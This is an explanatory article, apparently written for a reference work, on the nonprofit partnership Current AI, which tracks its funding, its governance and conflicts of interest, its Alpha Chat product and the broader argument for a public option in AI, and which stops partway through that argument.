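# Current AI and the attempt to build a public alternative to Big Tech's AI models

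## What Current AI is and how it came about

Current AI is a nonprofit partnership of governments, foundations and technology companies that funds and assembles artificial intelligence (AI) systems meant to serve the public. It launched at a summit in Paris in February 2025 with about $400 million in pledges. In July 2026, the technology news site The Next Web reported in *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind* that the organisation was building a free alternative to large companies' AI models. The article called the goal a "public option", a policy term for a service that a public body provides or guarantees to everyone, alongside private ones.

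Current AI is building an experimental chatbot, Alpha Chat, and a set of shared parts from which other people can make AI products. Both are open source, so anyone may inspect, change and reuse the code. Ten organisations built the chatbot in seven weeks, each supplying a piece. The chatbot uses Apertus, an existing Swiss language model. Current AI is not training its own rival to the frontier models, the most capable models available at a given time.

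### Models, weights and the stack

A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. A chatbot picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

A model's weights are the numbers it uses to calculate its output. The program converts the text into numbers, multiplies and adds these with the weights through many successive layers, and ends with a probability for every possible next fragment of text. A large model has billions of weights, and they account for most of the difference between one model and another, since the code around them is fairly standard. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model independently, while everyone else depends on whoever holds the weights for access. Constantin (2026) reported in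 *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* that Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open in October 2026 but kept those of Muse Wonder to itself.

Training sets the model's weights, which start as random numbers. A training program feeds the model a passage of text and checks how much probability the model gave to the fragment that actually came next. It then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability. After trillions of fragments, the model can continue almost any text plausibly, and further training on sample conversations teaches it to answer questions instead of extending them. Training a large model can take thousands of specialised chips weeks or months, which is a large part of why so few organisations attempt it.

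Inference means running the finished model, whose weights no longer change, to answer requests. Each answer costs little, but the provider of a free chatbot pays for every one, so its bill grows with the number of users. An organisation can avoid the expense of training by using a model whose weights someone else has published, as Current AI did with Apertus. It still has to pay for inference unless a partner covers the cost or users run the model on their own machines.

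The stack is the layers an AI product needs: chips, a computing service that provides access to them, data, a model, safety tools that screen inputs and outputs, and the application people see. Different companies can supply different layers, and a product that is open at one layer may depend on a single supplier at another. *Is Another AI Possible* (Rahman, 2025) argues that seven American firms, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, control most of the stack, from advanced chips through cloud computing to data. It also puts industry's share of notable AI models at 90.2%, and compares private investment of $109.1 billion in 2024 with public spending of $5.3 billion. If that account is right, publishing another open model would leave most of the dependence in place, because its users would still need other companies' chips and data centres. Current AI's present plan therefore covers the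 whole stack, although its original plan was narrower.

### From the Paris summit to the first products

The idea for Current AI was being discussed before the organisation had a name. Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's envoy for the AI Action Summit in Paris, attended a hearing of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, ahead of the summit. A deputy reminded her that she had recently spoken of creating a foundation for AI in the general interest, with 2.5 billion euros. AI in the general interest was the first of the summit's five themes. The others were work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance.

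Current AI launched at the summit on 11 February 2025. The weekend before, a group of technology executives and investors had published an open letter calling for AI "public goods". The group included the heads of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download, and Instacart, a grocery delivery firm. The launch press release, the MacArthur Foundation's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), listed France and eight other countries as partners, including Chile, Kenya, Germany and Switzerland. It listed Google and Salesforce among the core funders.

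The same release named Martin Tisné as the founder. Kahn (2025) noted in the Fortune article *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* that Tisné was also France's special envoy for public-interest AI at the summit and chief executive of the AI Collaborative, part of the philanthropy of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. His roles in both the host government and one of the core funders may help explain how so many parties came to sign up at once.

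Building an institution took longer. On Bluesky, Current AI (2025) announced an interim committee on 13 May and reported a closer partnership with Morocco on 2 July, during a national AI conference in Rabat. On 16 July it advertised there for an "initial CEO". Ayah Bdeir took the job in January 2026, eleven months after the launch.

Bdeir came from Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox web browser, where she had led AI strategy. Earlier, she worked in hardware and founded littleBits, which made electronic building blocks that snap together with magnets. According to the *Biography* on Ayah Bdeir's website, littleBits products reached 20,000 schools before the robotics company Sphero bought the business in 2019. She also co-wrote the first Open Source Hardware Definition, which sets out what makes a physical device open. Her background is in making products and in the open-source movement,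 while Tisné's posts were in philanthropy and diplomacy. After she arrived, Current AI's work also shifted towards products and open source.

The first results came in 2026:

- By July, Current AI had worked with the Indian government's language unit on Suno Sutra, a pocket-sized device that runs AI in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection.
- In June it awarded its first grants, $3.2 million to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon.
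- In July it launched Alpha Chat in Geneva.

By the time of the July article, Current AI had also agreed with the Japanese company Sakana AI, a supporter since the launch, to build a shared open stack for the Japanese language and for communities in the Global South. Alpha Chat is part of a wider project called AI Potluck. The project's home page, *AI built and owned by the public*, describes a product made entirely from open-source components. AI Potluck introduced a second version, Alpha v0.2, in an undated post, *Make AI Yours*, with a slogan promising users their own language, data and rules.

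### From three aims to "fund, build, bridge"

At its launch, Current AI announced three aims: data, openness and accountability. It aimed to widen access to valuable, locally relevant datasets in fields such as media, health care and education. For openness, it promised to promote standards and tools that keep AI accessible and adaptable. Accountability covered transparency, audits of AI systems, public engagement and ways to measure AI's social and environmental effects.

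Tisné told Kahn that the bottleneck for public goods in AI was data, not access to computing power. Much of the data a model would need to help cure cancer, or to help citizens analyse government policy, is not on the internet. Governments often hold such data in forms the public cannot easily access, and they could create other datasets that private companies cannot, provided they protect people's privacy. Tisné also wanted to support small models for specific uses, because developers can more easily check them for bias and they take less energy to train and run. Macron's statement at the launch, by contrast, promised partners access to infrastructure and computing power as well as data.

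Under this first plan, Current AI was mainly a funder. Kahn described an organisation that would make grants, and the MacArthur Foundation's summary, *New partnership to promote public interest AI*, also described what Current AI would fund. The press release referred to "developing and supporting" large initiatives, which left room for more than funding, but it did not mention a chatbot or a complete stack.

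By the middle of 2026, Bdeir was describing a broader mission of building and orchestrating a public-interest AI stack, from hardware up to applications. She described it in a podcast interview, which Graham edited as *Open Source Is Mischief*, when she had been in the job for nearly six months. Bdeir calls the three-part strategy "fund, build, bridge".

"Fund" is the grant programme for people who make technology in the public interest. One strand, on preserving culture, grew out of an incident that Bdeir recounted in the interview. She had asked an image generator for a flyer for an iftar, the meal that Muslims eat after each day's fast from food and drink in Ramadan. The picture showed small, nearly empty plates, orange hummus and no water. She spent most of a day trying to work out why, and attributed the result to training data full of colonial and Western images of the Arab world. After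 joining Current AI, she set up a programme for AI that enriches cultures rather than flattening them.

"Build" means gradually assembling the stack with outside developers, companies and governments, and Alpha Chat is the main example so far. "Bridge" means investing in networks and communities so that separate projects form a movement. It is the least concrete of the three, and Bdeir attached no project to it in the interview. The agreement with Sakana AI comes close to being a Bridge project because it connects work on Japanese with the needs of communities elsewhere, though it is also a plan to build something.

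Between its launch and this strategy, Current AI began making products as well as funding other people's, and expanded its focus from datasets and small models to every layer of the stack. The original aims survive mostly under "fund". The first grants pay for datasets in more than 50 African languages and for tools to audit AI systems, which match the old headings of data and accountability. Openness, previously one of three aims, is now the method for everything else. The move into products also weakens Tisné's point about the bottleneck, because a grant-maker for datasets can leave computing power to others, but an organisation that offers the public a chatbot needs it to generate every answer.

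Current AI has also sharpened its case to governments. Bdeir said in the interview that openness does not sell on its safety benefits alone. Its main attraction at present, she said, is resilience and sovereignty, because many governments fear that political decisions in Washington could affect the American technology companies they rely on. The argument was not wholly new, as Tisné had told Kahn at the launch that countries other than the United States and China were more "in the same boat" than they thought.

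### Legal form

It is hard to say what kind of legal body Current AI is. Kahn called it a foundation with an initial endowment, which matches the plan discussed in the French parliament. The launch release used the words "partnership" and "investment", and Current AI again used "partnership" when it advertised for a chief executive. The Next Web called it a nonprofit. Bdeir, speaking loosely, likened it to a mix of technology company, philanthropy and government organisation, and said this made it complicated to run.

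Of these terms, only "foundation" would normally name a legal form, and it came from the press the day before the organisation launched. The launch release, the coverage by Kahn and The Next Web, and Bdeir's biography don't give a country of registration, so both the legal form and the place of registration remain unclear. This gap matters more for a body that offers the public an alternative to corporate control than it would for most startups, because the law of the country of registration determines which accounts the body has to publish, what duties its directors have to its stated purpose, and who can remove them.

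## The money promised, the money spent and who gives it

Published figures for Current AI's money range from $3.2 million to $2.5 billion because they variously measure its fundraising target, the commitments funders have made, the part of those commitments they have paid, and the amount Current AI has spent. News reports often give two or three of these figures together, and a reader could easily mistake $400 million for the organisation's operating budget.

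| Quantity | Best figure | Date | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | $2.5 billion over five years | February 2025, unchanged in July 2026 | 100% |
| Commitments | Over $400 million | July 2026 | 16% |
| Money paid in | No figure in the launch release or press coverage | – | – |
| Spending (grants only) | $3.2 million | June 2026 | 0.13% |

### The target and the commitments

The $2.5 billion includes the $400 million. The MacArthur Foundation, a founding partner, described the $400 million on its page about the launch as an initial investment and the $2.5 billion as the total to raise over five years. By July 2026, seventeen months into that period, Current AI still had to raise about $2.1 billion, or nearly $50 million a month. At an even pace, it would have raised about $700 million by then.

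Commitments seem to have grown very little. They stood at $400 million at the launch. Five months later Current AI wrote of "over $400 million", and a year after that The Next Web reported that they topped $400 million. Because these figures are rounded, new pledges could have added a few tens of millions, but hardly more. Growth may have been slow partly because Current AI had no permanent chief executive for the first eleven months.

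Current AI may not have to raise all of its $2.5 billion target itself. Kahn wrote in 2025 that Current AI wanted to "raise" the money, while The Next Web wrote in 2026 that it wanted to "mobilise" it. In development finance, an organisation that mobilises money can count what others spend alongside it. By that definition, a government's spending on a language dataset could count towards the target if the government had agreed to work with Current AI, even if none of the money passed through Current AI's accounts.

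How much Current AI can spend each year depends on whether it may use the $400 million itself or only the returns on it. Kahn called the sum an endowment, which normally means a fund that a foundation invests to pay for its work from the returns. Current AI would have $20 million a year if it spent 5% annually, roughly the minimum that American law requires of most private foundations, and $80 million a year if it spent the whole sum over five years. The partners did not say in the launch release which they intended.

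Neither the release nor the press coverage gives the amount paid in, which would show what Current AI can do now. The Next Web says France "seeded" the organisation, which sounds like a completed payment, but the article gives only a total for commitments. Governments and foundations often pay large pledges in instalments. A parliament can cut next year's instalment, and a foundation can attach conditions to it, so Current AI could have much less than the committed $400 million in the bank.

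### Who promised the money

France's contribution is the only one with a figure in this coverage. The Next Web put it at 100 million euros. It also appears as 100 million dollars, but the difference is small because a euro was worth about $1.03 when Current AI launched. Either way, France promised roughly a quarter of the total. Neither the release nor the coverage breaks down the remaining $300 million or so by contributor, so an outsider cannot tell from them whether Google promised $5 million or $100 million.

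The lists of funders published in 2025 and 2026 differ mostly because they were abbreviated. The opening paragraphs of the launch release name the French government, the AI Collaborative, Google, the MacArthur Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and Salesforce. In July 2026, The Next Web listed France, the Ford and MacArthur foundations, DeepMind and Salesforce. Ford was already in the full list at the end of the MacArthur Foundation's release, and DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory. The 2026 article omits the McGovern Foundation and the AI Collaborative, but a short news report need not name every backer, so the omission doesn't show that they withdrew. The article also names no major funder that was missing at the launch, which fits with the nearly flat total.

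Current AI's seven main backers, which it calls "core partners", are one government, two companies and four philanthropic organisations. It separately lists five "supporters": Hugging Face, Instacart, Sakana AI, the French AI company Pleias and the Norrsken Foundation, which backs entrepreneurs. Kahn took the labels to suggest that supporters had committed less money than core partners.

The five supporters may have committed no money. The release also lists eleven individual "champions", who signed the open letter before the summit and include a founder or senior executive from each supporter. The partners thanked them for their expertise and insight and did not mention money from them. The supporters could simply be the organisations whose leaders signed the letter and agreed to lend their company's name as well.

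The position of the other governments is similar. The release lists Chile, Finland, Germany, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland as "country partners". According to the release, they committed to supporting the partnership and pledged to advance inclusive AI development, but it gives no sums. Gulf News' *11 tech bosses back launch of 'public interest' AI partnership* reported, from a Current AI statement, that the $400 million would come from governments including Germany, Finland, Chile and Nigeria. The release also mentions "other leading governments" among the sources of the investment, so some of them may have promised cash. However, France is the only government among the core partners, and the rest probably account for a small part of the total. They could contribute in other ways, such as by sharing data, which Tisné saw as the bottleneck. Access to a health ministry's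 records might be more useful to him than a small donation.

### The first grants

The four grants of June 2026 totalled $3.2 million, an average of $800,000 each. Toro (2026), a pseudonymous author on the social network Nostr, called them pilot grants and dated the announcement to 19 June. The Next Web's article of 20 July also dated them to June. The grants came sixteen months after the launch and amount to 0.8% of commitments and 0.13% of the target. Even the cautious endowment described above would release six times as much in one year.

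Current AI's total spending must be higher than that, because it also pays staff and has worked on Alpha Chat and the Suno Sutra device. Press coverage gives no costs for either project. Partners supplied parts of the chatbot, including computing power, possibly free of charge. On the other hand, recipients often get grants in stages, so Current AI may still have held some of the $3.2 million in July. The June round is the latest for which the press has reported a figure, and five months is enough time for a second round to have followed.

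"Scale is not always the measure," Bdeir told reporters when asked whether $3.2 million could make a difference. "That is the Big Tech paradigm." Her answer is reasonable for the grants themselves. A few hundred thousand dollars can pay speakers and transcribers to build a useful collection of recordings in a language that has almost none, and ten times the money would not necessarily make the collection ten times better. A small first round also lets a new funder find out which projects work before it commits more.

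The answer fits the rest of the plan less well. Bdeir has also called for a public alternative that is "available to anyone, for free", like the World Wide Web, and a service for anyone has to work at scale. Current AI also set itself a target of $2.5 billion, so it presumably thought size mattered. Small grants are a sensible way to run one part of the organisation, but they are little guide to whether the money for the other part will arrive.

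### Humanity AI and the technology companies

The closest comparison is Humanity AI, a joint fund set up by ten American foundations. Cummings (2026), in *Humanity AI's $500M Coalition Just Made Its First $18M Bet*, put its resources at $500 million over five years. That figure comes from the blog of a company that sells grant-writing tools, so it deserves some caution. Two of the founders, Ford and MacArthur, are also core partners of Current AI. A third founder, the Omidyar Network, houses the AI Collaborative. The two funds therefore share some donors, who have to decide how much of their AI money goes to each.

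Humanity AI announced "more than $18 million" in grants on 12 May 2026, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). Only $8 million of that went to organisations at the time. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 for each of ten groups and $3 million for AI Civics, a project that will hold community discussions in libraries. The other $10 million was for a later open call, which Humanity AI (2026) opened to American nonprofits on 10 September.

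On a like-for-like basis, Humanity AI awarded 1.6% of its pledged money in its first round and Current AI awarded 0.8%. Using the headline figure of $18 million would have made the gap look more than twice as wide. Both funds have started slowly relative to their totals, which suggests that the slow pace is not unique to Current AI. But Humanity AI's first grants pay mostly for policy research, journalism and advocacy, and organisations already doing such work can use $500,000 quickly. Current AI also intends to assemble and offer products, which takes longer to organise and costs far more to sustain.

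The companies to which Current AI wants to offer an alternative spend far more than it does. AIAIAI.FYI's *How much money is going into AI*, a running estimate compiled from company filings and other data, puts the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at $496.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.8 billion a day. At this rate, the four companies together spend as much as all Current AI's commitments in a little over five hours, and as much as its whole five-year target in less than a day and a half. The filings do not separate AI from other data centres, so the amount spent on AI is somewhat lower, but no plausible correction would bring it close to Current AI's funding.

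Current AI can be useful without matching this spending, because it builds on a model that others have already trained and can focus on languages and uses that large companies neglect. But the "public option" cannot mean building and running its own equivalent of everything these companies provide, because $400 million, or even $2.5 billion, is too little for that.

Even as a grant-maker, Current AI is small compared with some funders from the AI industry. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, describes its latest round of grants in *Supporting Communities* (2026). It gave $50 million to 163 American nonprofits, nearly sixteen times the amount Current AI gave in its first round. The average grant was about $307,000, less than half of Current AI's average. The money was unrestricted, and recipients could use any company's AI tools or none. A nonprofit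 looking for help with AI can therefore already get it from the industry on fairly generous terms, so Current AI has to offer something that this funding does not.

### What the companies gain

Two of Current AI's core partners, Google and Salesforce, sell AI themselves. Google sells access to its Gemini models and rents out computing power for running other people's AI, and Salesforce sells business software that includes AI. Both could still benefit from the free alternative they are helping to pay for.

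If Current AI pays for an open dataset in an African language, Google can train its models on it, as can anyone else. Salesforce builds products on top of language models, and good open ones could lower its costs. Developers who use an open model still need chips and data centres, which Google can rent to them. A company that faces European regulators may also value a joint project with the French state. At its present size, Current AI poses little threat to any company's sales.

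In the launch release, Macron said that Current AI would help develop "our own AI ecosystems in France and Europe". As a funder with that aim, France might favour French and European suppliers even where others would serve a community in Kenya or Brazil better.

These motives could affect which projects get money, though they don't make the projects any less useful to the public. A company with its own chatbot has reason to prefer funding datasets, which it can use, over funding a free rival service or a tool that exposes faults in its models. The June round offers some evidence against this kind of influence, because one of its purposes was to build tools for auditing AI systems, but four grants are too few to show a pattern.

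Company money also reaches at least one of Current AI's grantees by another route. The news site iAfrica reported that the Masakhane African Languages Hub ran a programme for datasets in 50 African languages with support from Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org, the Gates Foundation and public agencies in Britain and Canada. Google may therefore be supporting the hub both directly and through Current AI. This gives the hub a second source of income, but makes it harder to tell how much of its work would have gone ahead without the public partnership.

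Bdeir answers doubts about the backers by saying "they're not investors, they're funders". The distinction matters because an investor expects a financial return and may push a company to raise prices, sell its users' data or sell itself to a larger rival. Current AI does not face that pressure if its funders have given up any claim to a return. But if they pay in instalments, each funder can still influence it by threatening to withhold the next one. Even without a threat, staff who still have $2.1 billion to raise have good reason to avoid upsetting a current donor.

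Having several funders reduces this risk. Bdeir told the interviewer Hala Hanna that Current AI was building AI around a vision "not governed by any one country or any one company". France's quarter share is large, but the organisation could survive losing it. The same may be true of Google's or Salesforce's share, but checking this would require a list of sums by funder.

### Who governs Current AI

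The launch release names no board. Current AI announced its interim committee three months later, and the press coverage of 2026 does not describe the body that now oversees Bdeir. Toro wrote that Tisné chairs the organisation, but the post is pseudonymous and therefore weak evidence. Tisné also runs the AI Collaborative, one of the core partners, so if the post is correct, the same person would have a say in both what that funder gives and how Current AI uses it.

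Tisné also sits on the board of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings AI companies together with researchers and campaigners. The Partnership's *Our Team* page lists him alongside people from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and the Ford Foundation. His seat there shows how small this circle is, but it is not evidence of a conflict at Current AI, since the Partnership exists to bring such people together. The Partnership was also among the ten groups to which Humanity AI, which the Ford Foundation co-founded, gave $500,000.

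Two of the launch supporters have since become working partners, Hugging Face on Alpha Chat and Sakana AI on the Japanese stack. Mozilla, Bdeir's former employer, also contributed to the chatbot. These groups are natural partners for an organisation that wants open-source expertise, and it isn't clear that Current AI paid any of them. But if it starts paying partners, someone will have to decide whether a supporter's bid was the best one available.

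Other AI nonprofits have published rules for situations like these, and the strictest is to refuse company money. The Collective Intelligence Project, which studies how the public can help steer AI, is funded by philanthropic donations and accepts no funding from commercial partnerships, though it works with AI laboratories. Current AI gave up that option when it took on Google and Salesforce as core partners.

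The Partnership on AI accepts corporate money, but under the rules in its *Transparency and Governance*, its primary corporate funding always counts as general support, so a company cannot tie it to a particular programme. A similar rule at Current AI would let Google contribute to the general fund but not sponsor only the datasets it wanted for its own models.

GovAI, an AI governance research institute, asks anyone with a moderate or strong conflict of interest to withdraw from the decision, and anyone with a strong one to also refrain from sharing their opinions on it. It explained the policy with reference to Allan Dafoe, who chaired its advisory board while he held a post at DeepMind. At Current AI, such a rule would keep a Google employee out of the choice of a cloud supplier and Tisné out of negotiations over the AI Collaborative's next contribution.

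The launch release contains no rule of either kind, which is normal for a press release but leaves the question open. Neither rule would remove the influence funders have because they can stop paying. To remove it, Current AI would need either several years' funding in advance or a cap on the share of its income that any one company may provide.

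## What a public option for AI means and the argument for one

A public option is a reasonably priced service that a government offers to everyone alongside private ones. The phrase became familiar in the United States through proposals for government health insurance. The law professors Ganesh Sitaraman and Anne Alstott applied it much more widely in their 2019 book *The Public Option*. Sitaraman told his employer, Vanderbilt University (2019), that Americans had lived with public options such as public schools and swimming pools for generations without thinking of them that way. Public libraries are another example, and the Stanford Social Innovation Review pointed out in its review of the book that they can thrive alongside bookshops.

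The definition excludes services that only the state may provide, such as criminal courts, because their users have no private alternative. It also excludes help reserved for the poor, because a public option has to be universal. But the service doesn't have to be free. The Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, quotes the book's wording, "an important service at a reasonable cost". Libraries that lend books for free and post offices that charge for stamps both qualify. Bdeir's promise of free AI goes further than the definition requires.

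A service that is officially open to everyone can still miss many people. Sitaraman and Alstott (2021) conceded in *Challenges in Designing Equitable Public Options* that poor, rural and less-educated people, and people of colour, often lose out. A free chatbot that worked well only in English would similarly fail people who don't speak it.

In *Reviving Public Action*, Sitaraman and Alstott distinguish baseline public options from competitive ones. A baseline option gives everyone a basic benefit and lets them buy more elsewhere, as the American state pension does. With a competitive option, customers choose between a public service and a private one, as with the post office and FedEx. A baseline option for AI might give every resident a monthly allowance of questions to a decent model and leave heavy users to pay a company for the rest. A competitive one would need to be about as good as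 ChatGPT to win over its users.

The baseline form is more realistic for an organisation with Current AI's funds. It also fits the proposal in *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* (2024), in which the security expert Bruce Schneier called for a public option that would counterbalance corporate AI while leaving the companies' products in place.

### Public AI, public-interest AI and sovereign AI

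Writers on AI policy use three other terms for overlapping ideas. The broadest is public-interest AI, meaning AI meant to serve social goals, whoever owns or controls it. A company could build public-interest AI by giving rural clinics a free diagnostic model, then withdraw it a year later. Bdeir uses the term for Current AI's stack, and it is the safest description of the organisation's work because it depends only on the work's purpose.

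Sovereign AI is AI that a state or community can run and change without depending on a foreign supplier. Bayes Impact's *Sovereign AI for public services* describes public institutions that run Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, on their own machines so that citizens' data stays in-house. Google cannot switch off such a system. But AI can be fully sovereign even if citizens have no access to it and no say in what it does, as could happen under an authoritarian government.

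Public AI means AI systems that are open to everyone, answerable to the public and maintained as lasting public goods. Its advocates disagree about who can build it. *An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023) describes models that governments or other public bodies fund, provide and govern. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) counts only government efforts, and excludes open-source projects without government backing because governments do not direct them. The Harvard Ash Center also includes nonprofits. Current AI is a borderline case under the government-only definition, because governments back it but, according to Bdeir, no single country governs it.

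A public option is one way to deliver public AI. Sitaraman and Parek found three others in their survey of national programmes:

- Governments can outsource the work. The American government's pilot scheme for researchers mostly passes on computing power and software that AI companies have donated.
- They can fund networks of universities and nonprofits, as New York State does with Empire AI, a shared computing centre.
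- They can steer companies in which the state has a large stake or strong influence, as China does.

Under a public option, the government creates and runs the service itself. Current AI most resembles Empire AI, because governments supply money and leave the technical decisions to others. Current AI therefore isn't a public option in the strict sense, although the service it wants to offer could work like one for its users.

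### Three tests and five projects

The Public AI Network (2024), a coalition that promotes public AI, proposed three tests for it in a white paper, including public access and public accountability. Public access requires that everyone can use an essential capability for free or at cost. Publishing code is often not enough to pass, because people may lack the equipment, money or language to use it. Public accountability requires the public to have ultimate control. Asking the public for opinions meets this test only if developers have to change course when the public objects.

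The third test is whether the project is a permanent public good. Its funding has to last, and nobody should be able to privatize it. The Public AI Network cites Twitter and Reddit as warnings. Both offered nearly free access while users filled them with conversation, then restricted access to what users had built when investors wanted a return.

Other projects offer useful comparisons with Current AI and Apertus. ALIA is a Spanish model that specialises in the country's co-official languages. According to *Rewiring Democracy Now* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026), its developers trained it at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, released it in January 2025 to a rocky reception and followed it with an improved version that December. OLMo is a series of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American nonprofit that relies on Google and the chip maker Nvidia for computing power.

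The Inference Cooperative buys inference from several providers and offers it to members, who pay monthly dues and vote on how to run the organisation. It does not train models. Nathan Schneider, a university teacher who co-leads the research network Metagov, founded the cooperative. In *From AI rabbit holes to a warm den*, Schneider (2026) explained that inference suits a cooperative because its cost rises with use and it needs no large upfront investment.

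| Project | Public access | Public accountability | Permanent public good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current AI | Partly: open code and an experimental chatbot | Not shown: no known public vote or veto | Not shown: large pledges, but no lasting income |
| Apertus | Yes: free to download and to try online | Partly: public universities run it, apart from politics | Partly: public supercomputer, but donated computing for the free chat |
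| ALIA | Partly: open model that most people need someone to host | Partly: under public control through a state-backed centre | Partly: public computing, future funding uncertain |
| OLMo | Partly: fully open, but most people need a host | No: a private nonprofit decides | Partly: copies will last, new versions need donors |
| Inference Cooperative | Partly: dues start at $5 a month | Yes for members, no for everyone else | Partly: income from dues, at prices that will have to change |

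None of the five passes all three tests. Apertus comes closest, but it is less accountable than its public ownership suggests. Sanders and Schneier report that its developers kept the project largely independent of Swiss political institutions because they did not want to be obliged to take political input. The team wrote a charter of principles for the model and surveyed about 140 Swiss residents, who on average agreed with 97% of it. Broad principles such as privacy attract agreement easily, and the residents had no power to replace the ones they disliked. The developers plan to set up a more democratic process for later versions of the charter.

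OLMo shows how a project can produce something permanent without being accountable. In an interview with the Associated Press, Ali Farhadi, then Ai2's chief executive, described openness as the ability to understand what the developers did, change it and "fork" it, meaning continue from a copy in a new direction. If Ai2 closed, other people could carry on from its last release, but they can't make Ai2 train a model for their language while it is still running.

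The cooperative gives its users the most direct control, but its prices may not last. Inference Cooperative gives every member $15 of credit a month, whether they pay $5 or $20, according to its *AI, governed together*. A member who pays $5 and spends all the credit leaves a $10 shortfall, which takes two members paying $20 to cover. Many members pay $15, and some presumably leave credit unspent, so fees may cover usage for now. The cooperative expects that its price scale will have to change as use grows, and members will decide how.

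### The comparison with the World Wide Web

The World Wide Web, Bdeir's model for a free public alternative, is a set of shared standards for how browsers request pages, how text and links are marked up, and how addresses work. Tim Berners-Lee devised them at CERN, the European physics laboratory, which gave up its rights to the software in 1993. Anyone can write a browser or set up a website without paying a fee or getting permission. Each publisher pays for its own server and each reader pays for their own connection, so no central provider pays for it all.

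Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves just as much for others and nobody can easily be shut out. The web's standards and openly licensed model weights fit that description. But a chatbot also needs chips to work out each answer, and someone has to pay for them. Time on those chips is not a public good, because a chip that is busy with one person's question has less capacity for the next.

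*If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) describes frontier models as "impure public goods" for this reason. It compares them to a library whose books (the weights) are free but whose collection has grown so large that readers must hire a private guide (the hosting company) to find anything.

The Public AI Inference Utility is a nonprofit website where people can chat with Apertus for free. Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025) explains that national supercomputing centres can train a model but are not set up to serve the public around the clock. The utility therefore runs on donated chip time and advertising subsidies, with paid tiers planned. More than 15,000 people used it in its first week, according to Public AI. The donors include Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and public computing programmes in several countries. All of the utility's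 code is open, but if the donors stopped giving, the free service would have to find other money or shrink.

Part of Bdeir's comparison holds. Both the utility and the cooperative accept requests in the format OpenAI uses for its own models, so a developer can move a program from one provider to another with few changes. This format works much like a web standard, though a company designed it. The collection of open parts that Current AI is assembling could spread the same way, with every user paying for their own copy. The comparison is weakest for Alpha Chat, where one organisation and its partners have to handle every user's requests.

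The web is also a mixed precedent. Public money paid for much of the early work, but companies later built the services that most people use on top of it. In the letter that opens Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026), chief technology officer Raffi Krikorian recalls that Mozilla exists because one company tried to control how people reached the web. Open standards let others challenge that company but did not stop it from becoming dominant. A post office or a public broadcaster is a closer model for a public chatbot, because both have to fund a service every day.

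### The argument, step by step

Bdeir's short version of the argument, as The Next Web quoted it, is that if AI is going to reach into every part of life, "there has to be a public alternative". That leaves out several steps. The full argument has five premises:

1. AI is becoming necessary to ordinary life.
2. A few companies control it.
3. Regulation and competition will not correct this.
4. A public provider can supply something useful.
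5. A public provider will stay accountable to the public.

Someone who rejects any one of these can reasonably want to spend the money on something else.

### Need and concentration

The Public AI Network cites the history of other infrastructure to support the claim that AI is becoming necessary. The American government began charging a flat rate for letters across the continent in 1851, and national culture flourished as a result. Once everyone could rely on the service, people found uses for it that its planners had not foreseen.

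The obvious objection is that AI is useful but not necessary, since many people could give up a chatbot more easily than a bank account. Even Schneider, who founded an AI cooperative, does not allow AI in his classes, and the uses he mentions are research help and managing his family's printer.

But AI can become necessary to people who never chose it. If a university or a benefits office starts to work through an AI system, its students or claimants have to use it too. Schneider's university, for example, signed a large contract for ChatGPT with almost no consultation. A public alternative also takes time to build. Current AI took seventeen months to get from its launch to an experimental chatbot, so waiting until the need is beyond dispute would mean starting late. The premise that AI can become necessary is plausible for these institutional uses, but much less certain for chatbots in general.

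Whether a few companies control AI depends on the layer of the stack. The evidence is strongest for computing. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, which Sitaraman directs, describes cloud computing as a $600 billion market that Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate. The supply of advanced chips is also highly concentrated.

*A critique of the call for public AI* (Lockwood, 2024) rejects the idea that AI companies face little competition. Lockwood, who worked in government supercomputing before joining the AI infrastructure business, asks why so many people in the industry work more than 60 hours a week if nobody is threatening their employers. He also points out that the industry had no clear path to profit, which is unusual for a monopoly.

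Lockwood's evidence shows fierce rivalry, but a few firms can compete with each other and still keep everyone else out. He comes close to conceding this when he asks what an "innovative start-up" could mean in a business that builds data centres for billions of dollars. His objection is stronger for models. Mozilla found in September 2026 that the best open-weight model was three points behind the closed leader on a widely used index of ability, at 60% of the price. Customers have a real choice of models but much less choice about whose chips and data centres run them.

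### Regulation, competition and free models

Regulation can forbid a company from doing harm, but it cannot easily make the company serve people who bring in no profit. Tan and colleagues argue for this reason that governments need to build things as well as write rules. The Public AI Network adds that companies sometimes leave a market rather than comply, and cites Meta's 2024 decision to withhold a model from the European Union.

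Governments have not tried the strongest kinds of regulation, so it is too early to say that regulation has failed. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator itself published a plan for the cloud market that would separate cloud companies from their other businesses and make them treat all customers alike. Sitaraman and Alstott treat public options as one tool among several, and say that utility-style regulation may be a persuasive alternative in some cases. The case for a public option therefore needs a weaker but more plausible premise than its advocates sometimes use, which is that even good regulation would leave some important needs unmet.

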